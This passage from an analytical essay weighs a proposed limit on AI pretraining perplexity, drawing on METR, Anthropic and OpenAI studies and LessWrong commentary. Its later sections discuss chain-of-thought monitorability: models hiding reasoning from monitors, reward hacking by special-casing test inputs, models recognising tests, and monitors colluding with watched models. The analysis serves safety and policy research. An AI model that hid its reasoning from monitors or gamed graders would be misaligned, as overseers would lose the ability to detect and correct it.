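On December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested another reason. They think models also differ in how efficiently they use extra output tokens, Techkoll reports. A model that plans well, detects its mistakes and returns to an abandoned idea gets more from 50,000 tokens of reasoning than one that repeats the same steps, even if the two predict ordinary text equally well. The ECI and MCI let models write at length, so scores on both indexes depend on this skill as well as on good prediction.

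The balance between gains from better prediction and gains from better use of long answers could have shifted over time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI's models gained 3 points from better prediction and 12 from better use of long answers in 2025, then 10 and 5 in 2026. Capability would rise by 15 points in both years, with no break in the trend, even though the share of progress from outside pretraining had fallen from 80% to 33%.

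The research note presents this as a possible explanation, and METR reviews such notes less than its reports. The explanation fits Kaplan's table well. o1 and o3 predict text about as well as GPT-4o, and their extra points come from how they use a long answer.

This explanation requires one source of progress to slow down at about the time the other speeds up, and by a similar amount. That coincidence has a plausible cause, because a company that moves researchers and computing power into pretraining has less of both for reinforcement learning. The size of the change is harder to accept. Even with the lower estimate from GPT-4.5, the 2026 decline in log-perplexity would be worth 17 points a year, about the same as the frontier's total gain of 16.6, so OpenAI's other methods would have had to stop contributing. More likely, a given drop in log-perplexity is worth less now than it was in 2024,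 the indexes don't capture some of the gain, or OpenAI's curve overstates the improvement.

METR's hypothesis can be tested by limiting each model to a small, fixed number of output tokens, so that it must answer almost immediately. Skill at using long answers should then matter much less. If the hypothesis is right, these scores should show a break in early 2026.

### A company catching up

In its note, METR tries to explain why capability didn't accelerate. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation for why log-perplexity did. According to gw, it was basically common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, the company produced a model codenamed Spud, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The bend in METR's chart falls at almost the same time.

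gw's account of what followed has three steps. OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years' worth of ordinary research progress in one go, and then scaled up quickly with computing power that it had been unable to use well. The timing works, in gw's estimate. There were five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three to four months, so a few overlapping runs could fit. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

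Other evidence gives this account good support. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar log-perplexities, so part of OpenAI's progress in 2026 only brought its main models back to a level the company had already reached in February 2025. Anthropic's curve also supports the account. METR added an update after Kaplan published the curve, and Techkoll summarizes that Anthropic's log-perplexity also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's curve was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, which left Anthropic with less to catch up on.

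OpenAI and Anthropic measured their models on different text, so the heights of their curves aren't comparable. oaoage's report treats the slopes as comparable, but they are only roughly so, because a given improvement changes the score less on text that is easy to predict. It is safer to compare each company's recent slope with its own earlier one, as METR does for OpenAI with its factor of seven.

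If OpenAI was mostly catching up, the fast decline should end. Log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 in 2022 to just under 0.8 in late 2026, an average of roughly 0.05 a year. A return to that pace would lower it by another 0.05 in the next year, while a lasting acceleration would lower it by 0.156. That difference is large enough that we should be able to tell which is right after a few more models. Until then, catching up seems the more likely explanation for much of the bend, though probably not all of it, because Anthropic's curve steepened a little too.

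### Could the bend be a measurement artefact?

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact. That would explain both observations, because if prediction never really improved faster, we wouldn't expect capability to jump.

A change of tokenizer could distort the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, and in 2024 OpenAI switched to o200k, which has a vocabulary about twice as large, for GPT-4o. If the larger vocabulary produced 5% fewer tokens and OpenAI made no correction, the same model's score would rise from 0.90 to about 0.95, a difference equal to more than two years of progress at the slow rate. The flat stretch after GPT-4 might therefore hide some real improvement, which would make the contrast with 2026 smaller. But the switch can't have caused the sharp fall in 2026, because it happened two years earlier.

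Anthropic's curve is evidence that the pattern isn't purely an artefact, because a quirk of OpenAI's test files wouldn't affect measurements on Anthropic's code. It doesn't address Ord's objection to measuring on code, since oaoage reports that both companies do so. If every developer has recently put more code into training, both curves would steepen.

### Anthropic's acceleration came at a different time

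Growth in the ECI sped up once, in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist broke the trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, and found that the acceleration was at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. That change is visible in the ordinary ECI, without Anthropic's internal data.

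Many people attribute Anthropic's later acceleration to coding agents that help with AI research. nostalgebraist suggests it may instead be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI. Each company had a single doubling of about the same size, and nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's, because the agents weren't good enough then.

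nostalgebraist's challenge is fair, but Kaplan's table complicates it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already a reasoning model in February 2025, and it scored 7 points more than its predecessor from only four months earlier. nostalgebraist can be right only if Anthropic began with a modest amount of this training and scaled it up late in the year, which is possible. 凤凰网, citing Kaplan's post, reports that the company now has thousands of reinforcement learning environments.

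Bigger base models may also have contributed. Anthropic's trend line for its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Opus 4.7 is only 1 point above that line, while Claude Mythos Preview, from a family of larger models, is 5.8 points above it. METR puts the recent trend in Anthropic's AECI scores at about 29 points a year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different selections of models and thinks a substantial one-time jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also matches the data quite well.

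A perplexity limit might have prevented this jump. If Mythos scored higher because it had a better base model, some of Anthropic's 2026 acceleration came from pretraining. Anthropic hasn't published the AECI scores of most of its internal models, or enough detail to determine how much of the acceleration did.

dprkay also noticed that two unnamed models on the chart share release dates with public ones, and takes each pair to be different versions of one pretrained model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points. If that guess is right, later training was still raising scores with the pretraining unchanged, but without the dates of the two versions this gives no yearly rate.

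### What carries over from open models to closed ones

Ivanov writes that it is "far from given" that the open-weight result transfers to closed models. The closed frontier gains 16.6 ECI points a year, so to match the open-weight share of 52%, closed models would need to gain about 8.6 points a year at fixed log-perplexity. OpenAI improved faster than that from o1 to o3, but it is much less clear whether it has kept up such a pace since.

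Gains at fixed log-perplexity could be smaller or larger at OpenAI and Anthropic than at open-weight developers. Open-weight developers can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, which would make these gains easier for them, while a company at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. But the leading closed companies can spend far more on reinforcement learning and may have better unpublished methods.

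Ivanov's regression could be run on OpenAI's models, since the company has published log-perplexities for its base models and Epoch scores its released ones, but the 2026 bend in log-perplexity would distort the result. If capability rose in a perfectly straight line while log-perplexity bent sharply, the equation would fit best with zero weight on log-perplexity and the whole trend assigned to release date. This would imply that 100% of OpenAI's progress came from outside pretraining, which can't be right if better base models improve capability at all. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 suggests that they do. The error would come from the regression's assumption that gains at fixed log-perplexity arrive at a steady rate, which contradicts METR's hypothesis.

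| Company and period | Log-perplexity | Capability | Share of gains from outside pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o to o3 | Nearly flat | Up 22 AECI points | Close to 100% |
| OpenAI, since February 2026 | Falling about seven times faster | No break in the trend | Probably much lower than before |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly flat | Up 10 AECI points | Close to 100% |
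| Anthropic, 2026 | Falling, perhaps faster than before | Rising faster since late 2025 | Unknown |
| Open-weight reasoning models, January 2025 to July 2026 | Improving | Frontier up 13.3 ECI points a year | About 52% |

Ivanov's sample covers 18 months and several developers, and the 52% averages over any differences between them, so it isn't a reliable constant for a particular company. A limit adopted in 2024 would have had almost no effect on OpenAI between GPT-4o and o3, because the company was hardly improving its base models. The same limit in 2026 would have blocked OpenAI's fastest base-model improvement since GPT-3.5.

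## How much would a perplexity limit slow AI progress?

Open-weight models with equally good base models still improve about half as fast as the frontier. Ivanov infers from this that a rule that stops base models from improving can at most halve the speed of AI progress. This holds only if the result also applies to closed models, which Ivanov does not assume.

The share can be turned into time. If progress continues at a share s of its normal pace, a gain that normally takes t months will take t/s months, so

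$$\text{delay} = t\left(\frac{1}{s}-1\right)$$

| Share of normal pace | Time for a gain that normally takes 12 months | Progress lost during a 12-month limit |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (high end) | 16 months | 3 months |
| 52% (central estimate) | 23 months | 6 months |
| 35% (low end) | 34 months | 8 months |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. A capability that was a year away would arrive 11 months late only if the limit stayed in force for 23 months. If developers dropped the limit after 12 months, the frontier would be about six months behind where it would have been without the limit. A four-month limit would delay the frontier by only about two months.

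These figures also assume that the limit constrains developers from the first day. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, and OpenAI's newest model is just under 0.8. If developers set the first limit at 0.70, it wouldn't slow progress until OpenAI reached it, which would take roughly eight months at the 2026 pace of 0.156 a year, or two years at the average pace since 2022. Even a limit at today's level might have little visible effect at first. Don't Worry About the Vase notes a further gap in log-perplexity between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model, so the company already has a better base model than the public has seen, and it could still post-train and release that model.

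The words "at most" are too strong. Ivanov's interval goes down to 35%, which would cut the pace by nearly two thirds. Ivanov may have meant that loopholes could only weaken a limit, which is true. But a limit would also put developers under conditions that didn't apply to any of the 19 models in the sample. Some of those conditions would speed up progress at fixed log-perplexity and others would slow it down.

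### Moving resources into post-training

During Ivanov's 18 months, developers divided their researchers and computing power between pretraining and everything else. Under a limit, post-training would be the best remaining use for much of the pretraining share. Kaplan expects companies to step up reinforcement learning if a limit covers only pretraining, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

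A company that spends equally on pretraining and post-training could double its post-training budget by moving its whole pretraining budget there. Research usually has diminishing returns, so suppose that gains rise with the square root of spending. The rate of improvement at fixed perplexity would then rise from 6.9 to about 9.8 points a year, or 73% of the normal 13.3. A gain that normally takes 12 months would take 16 months, compared with 23 without the extra spending. To cancel the slowdown completely, the company would need about 3.7 times its original post-training budget.

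Real companies would probably manage less than this at first. The same processors can run pretraining or reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning also needs tasks and reliable graders, which take time to build, and pretraining experts would need time to learn how to grade software agents.

OpenAI's history gives some idea of what a company can do without better pretraining. Apart from GPT-4.5, its base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet it led the frontier for part of that time. From o1 to o3, its models gained about 13 ECI points a year at nearly constant log-perplexity, around 80% of the closed frontier's current trend of 16.6 points a year. At that rate, progress that normally takes 12 months would take only about 15.

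But OpenAI had then only recently started training models to reason, and a company can only start doing that once. Someone extrapolating from early 2024 would not have predicted the doublings in OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates of improvement that nostalgebraist describes. A forecast for a limit that starts in 2027 could be just as wrong, because we don't know whether somebody will find another new method.

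The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has analyzed OpenAI's proposal. Larsen and colleagues there find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build even smarter AIs despite the limit. In that case, the limit would delay the first such researcher but do little to restrain later progress, and the 52% would be almost irrelevant. They are unsure how far post-training can go without better base models, and the small-scale experiments on reinforcement learning don't settle the question.

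### Why the slowdown could be larger

The developers in Ivanov's sample kept replacing their base models, so they rarely had to get several years of gains out of one, as they would under a long-lasting perplexity limit. Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes solves a problem by luck, and each round of training uses up some of the problems where that can happen.

Suppose gains on a fixed base start at 6.9 points in the first year and shrink by 30% each year after that. They would be 4.8 points in the second year and 3.4 in the third. Gaining 13.3 points, a normal year's progress, would take about 30 months instead of 23. The developer would never complete a second such gain, because the yearly gains add up to

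$$\frac{6.9}{1-0.7} = 23 \text{ points}$$

however long the limit lasts, and two normal years are worth 26.6. With a constant 6.9 points a year, by contrast, there is no ceiling at all. Eighteen months of data from changing base models can't tell us which of these is closer to the truth.

A better base model may also make each improvement in post-training worth more. Ivanov's equation is additive, meaning that another year of progress outside pretraining adds the same number of points to a weak base model as to a strong one. An equation that allowed for complementarity would have an extra term:

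$$\text{ECI} = a + bL + ct + dLt + \varepsilon$$

The yearly gain at fixed log-perplexity is now c + dL. If d is negative, models with lower log-perplexity improve faster. In the study of 2,400 open-weight models described earlier, the ceiling on hard mathematics problems rose mainly for models with the most pretraining computation, which is some evidence that d is negative.

Complementarity would make the slowdown larger each year. Suppose post-training adds 6.9 points a year on today's best base model, and each year's normal improvement in base models would raise that figure by 1.5. Without a limit, progress would be 13.3 points in the first year, 14.8 in the second and 16.3 in the third. With a limit, it would stay at 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the normal pace in the first year, 47% in the second and 42% in the third. But complementarity may also make the slowdown smaller at the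 start, because the best base models today are better than most of those in Ivanov's sample and so may already be gaining more than 6.9 points a year from post-training.

The open-weight rate may also depend on closed models. A Chinese developer can train its model on the outputs of an American one. If the American model has a better base than last year's, some of that improvement reaches the Chinese model through post-training, and Ivanov's regression would count it as progress at fixed log-perplexity. This source of progress would shrink if a shared limit froze the American base models too.

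The regression can't measure the size of this source. If, for example, 2 of the 6.9 points came from better closed base models, a shared limit would leave 4.9 points a year, or 37% of the normal pace, and 12 months of progress would take about 33 months. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counts a similar effect in favour of American rules, since Chinese companies would have less capable models to distill from and worse algorithms to steal. A perplexity limit would have less of this effect than a full pause, because American models would still improve through post-training and Chinese developers could still copy those gains.

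Companies at the closed frontier never had this source of progress to lose, so there is a reason to start from a figure below 52% when applying Ivanov's result to them. However, they can distill from their own larger unreleased models, and a limit that froze those models would remove some of the benefit of distillation.

If the limit lasted a year or less, the movement of money and people into post-training seems likely to matter more than diminishing returns, so the slowdown would probably be smaller than Ivanov's central estimate. If it lasted three or four years, I'd expect diminishing returns to matter more and the slowdown to be larger than that estimate, unless AI systems had taken over most of the research by then.

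### Research saved for later

Companies could keep learning about training under a perplexity limit. Zach Stein-Perlman objected in a comment on Manheim's post that companies under a limit on model capabilities "keep accumulating algorithmic progress", and that if China stole it, the slowdown would probably end suddenly. This accumulated progress is usually called an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a developer that pauses its larger training runs and later resumes them will merely return to its old rate of progress or catch up to where it would have been.

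On Ivanov's figures, a 12-month limit would hold back about 6.4 ECI points of progress from better base models. What happens afterwards depends on how much of that the developer has saved up:

| Share of held-back progress saved | Jump after the limit ends | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 5.8 months |
| Half | 3.2 points | 2.9 months |
| All | 6.4 points | None |

Much pretraining research could probably continue under a perplexity limit. Developers test a new training method on small models first, then check whether the improvement holds as the models get larger. None of these test models would come near the limit. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, calls such experiments essential before an expensive pretraining run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025)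 estimates the computation used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concludes that caps on computing power alone would be unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. A perplexity limit wouldn't cap computing power, so companies could keep building data centres while it lasted.

Some methods, however, show their value only in very large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if much algorithmic progress depends on such methods, it might be far slower when developers can't increase the scale of training, but counts METR's finding of "no foreseeable bottlenecks" as evidence against this idea. Davidson was writing about fixed computing power, but a perplexity limit would also rule out many of the runs in which researchers would discover these methods. Slower progress in finished models would also give researchers less capable AI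 assistants, so they would probably save up fewer methods than they would have discovered without the limit.

OpenAI's catch-up in 2026 may already be an example. If gw is right about its cause, a lab can use saved-up pretraining progress very quickly, though the largest training runs still take an estimated three to four months. But the ECI shows no matching jump, which suggests that this progress may improve finished models less dramatically than the log-perplexity curve implies.

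### The AI Futures Project's verdict

In an analysis published on December 2, 2026, Larsen and colleagues assume a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They conclude that this "would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals".

Overhang is one of their main concerns. A company that broke the limit, or waited for others to relax it, could return very quickly towards the original trend, and leaked or stolen methods could speed up its rivals. But they point out that almost every way of slowing AI has this problem. For example, companies that move computing power away from research can move it back, and if they delay using their new models, the models are ready when the delay ends. A perplexity limit should create somewhat less overhang than a cap on general capabilities, because companies can keep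 using their advances in post-training.

They also argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier. Companies might never release the whole overhang at once, either because the limit stays in place or because they lift it gradually. An appendix models how the proposals would affect capabilities over time.

Their other main concern is that companies could game the limit. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick. To catch subtler ones, Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and datasets, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Stein-Perlman thinks perplexity is very easy to game. Manheim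 replied that most plausible alternatives are easier to game, but agreed that a company could sabotage its model's score on a particular dataset.

The limit is incomplete because it leaves companies free to improve post-training, but Larsen and colleagues don't see that as a reason to reject it. A lasting slowdown would need other rules, and a first shared standard could make those easier to add. The risk is that companies adopt the limit and then treat the problem as solved. Larsen and colleagues think the benefit of having a real standard most likely outweighs that risk, which is a political judgement more than a technical one. They would favour the proposal much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused research, for example by limiting work on pretraining algorithms.

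The group's preferred alternative, proposed by Larsen and Dean (2026) in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, is to cap the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. At Ivanov's 52%, a perplexity limit that stayed in force throughout would delay a capability that was 13 months away by a year. At 75%, the capability would have to be three years away for the delay to be that long. The comparison is loose because a constant yearly rate would be a poor guide to progress during an intelligence explosion.

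Ivanov, too, thinks an incomplete limit might be worth having. Halving the pace is better than doing nothing, and may even be the right amount, depending on how long the safety work takes. Suppose a dangerous capability is 12 months away and researchers need 18 months to develop a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. At 52% of the normal pace, the capability would arrive after 23 months, five months after the new monitors were ready. At 75%, it would arrive after 16 months, two months before they were ready.

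## Is the progress a limit would allow more dangerous, and what could restrain it?

A perplexity limit that stops half of AI progress won't necessarily prevent half of the risk. Gains from better prediction may be more or less dangerous than equal gains from post-training. Developers would also probably work harder on post-training once they could no longer improve their base models.

Ivanov estimates that in a normal year, open-weight models gain roughly 6.4 ECI points from better base models and 6.9 from everything else. A limit would remove the gain from base models. The other gain might stay at 6.9, or rise to about 9.8 if developers doubled their spending on post-training and gains grew with the square root of spending. The table shows how a limit would change the risk added each year, assuming every point from the same source adds the same risk.

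| Risk of a post-training point compared with a pretraining point | Change in yearly risk, post-training spending constant | Change in yearly risk, post-training spending doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Half | −65% | −50% |
| Equal | −48% | −27% |
| Twice | −32% | −3% |
| Three times | −24% | +8% |

With doubled spending, the limit would increase overall risk if a post-training point were more than about 2.2 times as dangerous as a pretraining point, but nobody has measured that ratio. Risk doesn't really add up point by point, and the calculation leaves out the value of extra time for safety research. Still, someone could accept the 52% and think the limit harmful, or think it would do more good than the 52% suggests.

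### Reasoning that a model never writes down

Pachocki thinks surprising capabilities come mainly from better prediction, which implies that most of the danger lies in pretraining. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, at nearly equal log-perplexity, shows that post-training can also add a lot of capability. A defender of Pachocki could reply that those gains came in areas OpenAI was targeting, like mathematics and code, while a better base model may improve at things nobody was training for or testing.

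A more concrete argument concerns monitoring. Chain-of-thought monitors can catch a harmful plan only if the model writes it down. On hard tasks, models usually have to write out their reasoning, because they can work out only so much while producing a single token. A model with a better base can work out more before it writes anything, so it can also hide more of its reasoning.

OpenAI studied this in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), which Pachocki co-authored. Monitorability is how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. The researchers used two proxies for it: how capable a model is when it writes no reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning shows (controllability). A model that is good at either could more easily hide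 a harmful plan from a monitor.

They then looked at how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data affect the two proxies. Unwritten reasoning improved closely in step with falling base-model perplexity, and some changes to architecture also improved it. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. Each stage of training can therefore weaken monitoring in a different way. Wang, Low and colleagues call their proxies imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Twelve days later, Pachocki cited the study in an essay to support his forecast that current methods of checking alignment would degrade further.

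This is probably the best reason to use perplexity in a limit. If a company's safety case depends on reading its models' reasoning, the log-perplexity of the next base model gives some warning of when reading the reasoning will stop working, before anyone has post-trained the model. draganover wants every frontier laboratory to publish, as OpenAI has, how its base models' perplexities relate to their time horizons without written reasoning.

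An earlier experiment also supports limiting pretraining. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) studied a family of models whose pretraining computation differed by up to a factor of 100, all given reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers varied how long each model reasoned to compare models of different sizes at equal capability. A small model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Choosing the small model takes more computation and slightly lowers capability, which the paper calls a monitorability tax.

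A perplexity limit would in effect impose that tax on every developer, because longer reasoning on an existing base model would be one of the main ways left to raise scores. The result needs to be replicated, though, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one was well off the trend.

The same researchers tracked monitorability through two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose early on, then changed little. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models' control over their written reasoning fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning, and rose somewhat with model size. Less reassuringly, Wang, Low and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase this control. The results may differ because the training differed, and researchers had warned in 2025 that much larger runs could behave differently. The evidence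 that better base models make monitoring harder has been more consistent than the evidence that reinforcement learning does.

A perplexity limit could still miss changes in architecture. According to draganover, GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its intermediate results through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Looping lets a model reason more without writing it out, which could improve the model more than its log-perplexity would suggest. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

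### What reinforcement learning may teach

Kaplan sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. Developers could also manipulate it by reporting worse perplexity without making their models less capable. Finally, a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous path, according to oaoage's summary of Kaplan's argument. Kaplan presents this last judgement as preliminary.

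Kaplan is partly concerned about flawed training environments. An environment is a task and the software that grades attempts at it, and a flawed one rewards something its designers didn't want. Suppose a model is asked to fix a bug, but instead of fixing it, the model passes the tests by recognising their inputs and returning the expected outputs. The grader rewards this as it would a correct solution, so training makes the whole attempt more likely, including any reasoning that led to the cheating.

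A base model may have been trained on a lot of text about cheating and be able to imitate it, but pretraining doesn't reward cheating for succeeding.

The problem is harder when there are many environments. If a developer had 5,000 and only 1% were exploitable, the model could learn to cheat from 50 of them. A company that suddenly moved its pretraining budget into reinforcement learning would need many new environments quickly, and would probably check each one less carefully.

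Flawed rewards can also make the resulting behaviour harder to detect. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies this problem and begins to mitigate it. The paper also lists other threats to monitoring. Developers may penalise models for what a monitor finds in their reasoning, or accidentally let the grader see that reasoning. Even if the grader sees only the final answer, training on the answer can change the reasoning, because the same network produces both. These threats all arise when developers reward models. The remaining threat, reasoning inside the network instead of in text, is closer to the concern about base models.

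None of this gives a number for the first column of the table. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, observes that discussion of how models' traits change during reinforcement learning relies mostly on qualitative arguments. It offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements on the largest training runs could show whether extra reinforcement learning makes misaligned traits more common, or whether the problem comes mainly from a few bad environments that developers could fix.

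Post-training can also make models easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

Here C is the chain of thought, Y is the output and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Say a model complies with half of a set of harmful requests. Before reading the reasoning, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about whether the model will comply. If the reasoning makes the observer 90% sure either way, 0.47 bits remain, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

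The method needs no monitor during training, so it doesn't teach models to fool one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor because of training that compressed it, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning was undamaged. These results are encouraging, but a chain of thought can help predict what a model will do without revealing the model's reasons.

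A loss limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable finished model. That makes little sense if the concern is what finished models can do. It makes more sense if the concern is what developers could build next, since GPT-4.5 was the better starting point for reinforcement learning and probably better at reasoning silently. But the limit would still need another measure alongside it to deal with finished models as capable as o3.

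Better base models seem more likely than reinforcement learning to defeat today's monitors, but reinforcement learning seems more likely to give models habits that need monitoring. A brief limit would probably reduce risk if reinforcement learning grew at its ordinary rate. It is less clear that a long limit would reduce risk if companies responded by rushing thousands of new environments into use.

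### Rules that reach post-training

Kaplan proposes combining several measures, which oaoage lists as overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic also says it will share data with OpenAI and others. Other proposals would give outsiders access to the laboratories, cap computing power, or delay the use of new models.

| Rule | What it measures | Covers post-training? | Covers later elicitation? | Main weakness |
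|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on capability score | Benchmark results of the finished model | Yes | Only with a safety margin | Benchmarks become too easy |
| Tests of monitor evasion | Whether a model can misbehave unnoticed | Yes | Only if testers repeat them | Models may recognise a test |
| Tracking AI's effect on research | How much faster AI makes AI development | Yes | Yes, inside the company | The evidence is hard to interpret |
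| Outside evaluators with internal access | Whatever the company lets them see | Yes | Yes, inside the company | The company controls what they can publish |
| Compute cap | Computation spent on improving AI | Yes | Not computation that users pay for | Better methods need less computation |
| Delay before deployment | Time between training and first use | Yes, if every update restarts the clock | No, but testers get more time | A delay in public release still allows internal use |

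### Testing the finished model

A limit on capability scores would rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in the expected order. It would also count gains from longer reasoning and good agent software, if the testers used them. Don't Worry About the Vase noted on November 30 that Anthropic had said it preferred capability evaluations but hadn't named a concrete metric. Kaplan's use of the AECI four days later partly answers that complaint. Still, a company shouldn't be the only one choosing the tests behind its own limit, and Anthropic has changed which evaluations go into the AECI.

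The larger problem is finding tests that are hard enough. By Epoch AI's formula, a model with an ECI of 170 should score 99.4% on ARC-AGI, and one with an ECI of 180 should score 99.9%, so a few faulty questions could hide a ten-point difference in ECI. Kinniment and colleagues report that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure just as they improve rapidly. A score limit would therefore be least precise for the models that most need assessing. Log-perplexity doesn't saturate in this way until it nears its floor, which is unknown. Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that it has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

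Tests of monitor evasion bear more directly on the risk Pachocki wants to control. OpenAI's 2025 suite has 13 evaluations of three kinds, across 24 environments. In the first kind, the tester changes something about the task, for example by adding a hint, and checks whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. In the second, the tester uses problems with only a few valid solutions and checks whether the monitor identifies the steps the model took. In the third, the monitor has to predict a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

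The suite's score is the share of bad cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad cases and leaves 95% of the innocent ones unflagged scores about 0.86, while one that flags everything scores zero.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) suggests how companies might report such results. It divides successful monitoring into a chain of five conditions, each with its own indicator. The last condition is that the monitor catches the harm, which it can fail to do if it is too weak or colludes with the model it is watching. When several indicators show a problem, the earliest in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. A rule could require a developer to pause when any condition fails, which would be easier to enforce than a general promise to keep models monitorable.

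The tests require more runs as models improve, because misbehaviour becomes rarer. Estimating a 90% catch rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 35 cases of misbehaviour. Collecting them would take 350 runs if the model misbehaves in one run out of ten, but 35,000 if it misbehaves in one out of a thousand. Testers can set up situations designed to elicit misbehaviour, but these are less realistic, and a model that detects a test may behave well until it is over.

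Outsiders also can't repeat most of these tests without the developer's help. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed companies' documentation in May 2026 and found that OpenAI showed customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. A 2025 position paper that Pachocki co-wrote asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and the EU's code of practice already provides for filing that report with the AI Office, according to Constantin. A filing lets a regulator see a decline in monitorability, but it doesn't by itself stop a company from going further.

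### Watching the research itself

A company's own research can speed up dangerously while its public models stay under every limit. Kaplan says he wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, where AI systems build better AI systems unsupervised. Directly measuring how much AI accelerates research would detect such a speedup whether it came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or better agent software. Lorica thinks AI's share of development work and the ability to monitor that work deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

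Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of three things: how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. AI's share of the work is easier to report than the resulting speed-up, but the two can differ a lot. If AI does a fraction f of the work k times as fast as people, and the tasks follow one another, then

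$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}$$

If AI works ten times as fast as people, research speeds up by a factor of 1.8 when AI does half of the work and by a factor of 5.3 when it does 90%. A company could therefore report a steady rise in AI's share of the work while the pace of its research rose more and more steeply.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which gave METR a high level of access. Much of the evidence that METR saw but could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about what it showed overall. A rule that takes effect at, say, a threefold speed-up would need clearer evidence than this.

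The assessment also shows the limits of outside evaluation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR was still free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that there were redactions. Readers have to trust METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence behind it, but that is better than having to trust Anthropic's alone.

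Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures like those in its snapshot. Apollo Research has announced a pilot towards a similar arrangement at OpenAI. Evaluators don't limit anything, but most other rules depend on them. A perplexity limit, for example, requires an outsider to confirm that the company reports its figures honestly.

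### Limiting computation and time

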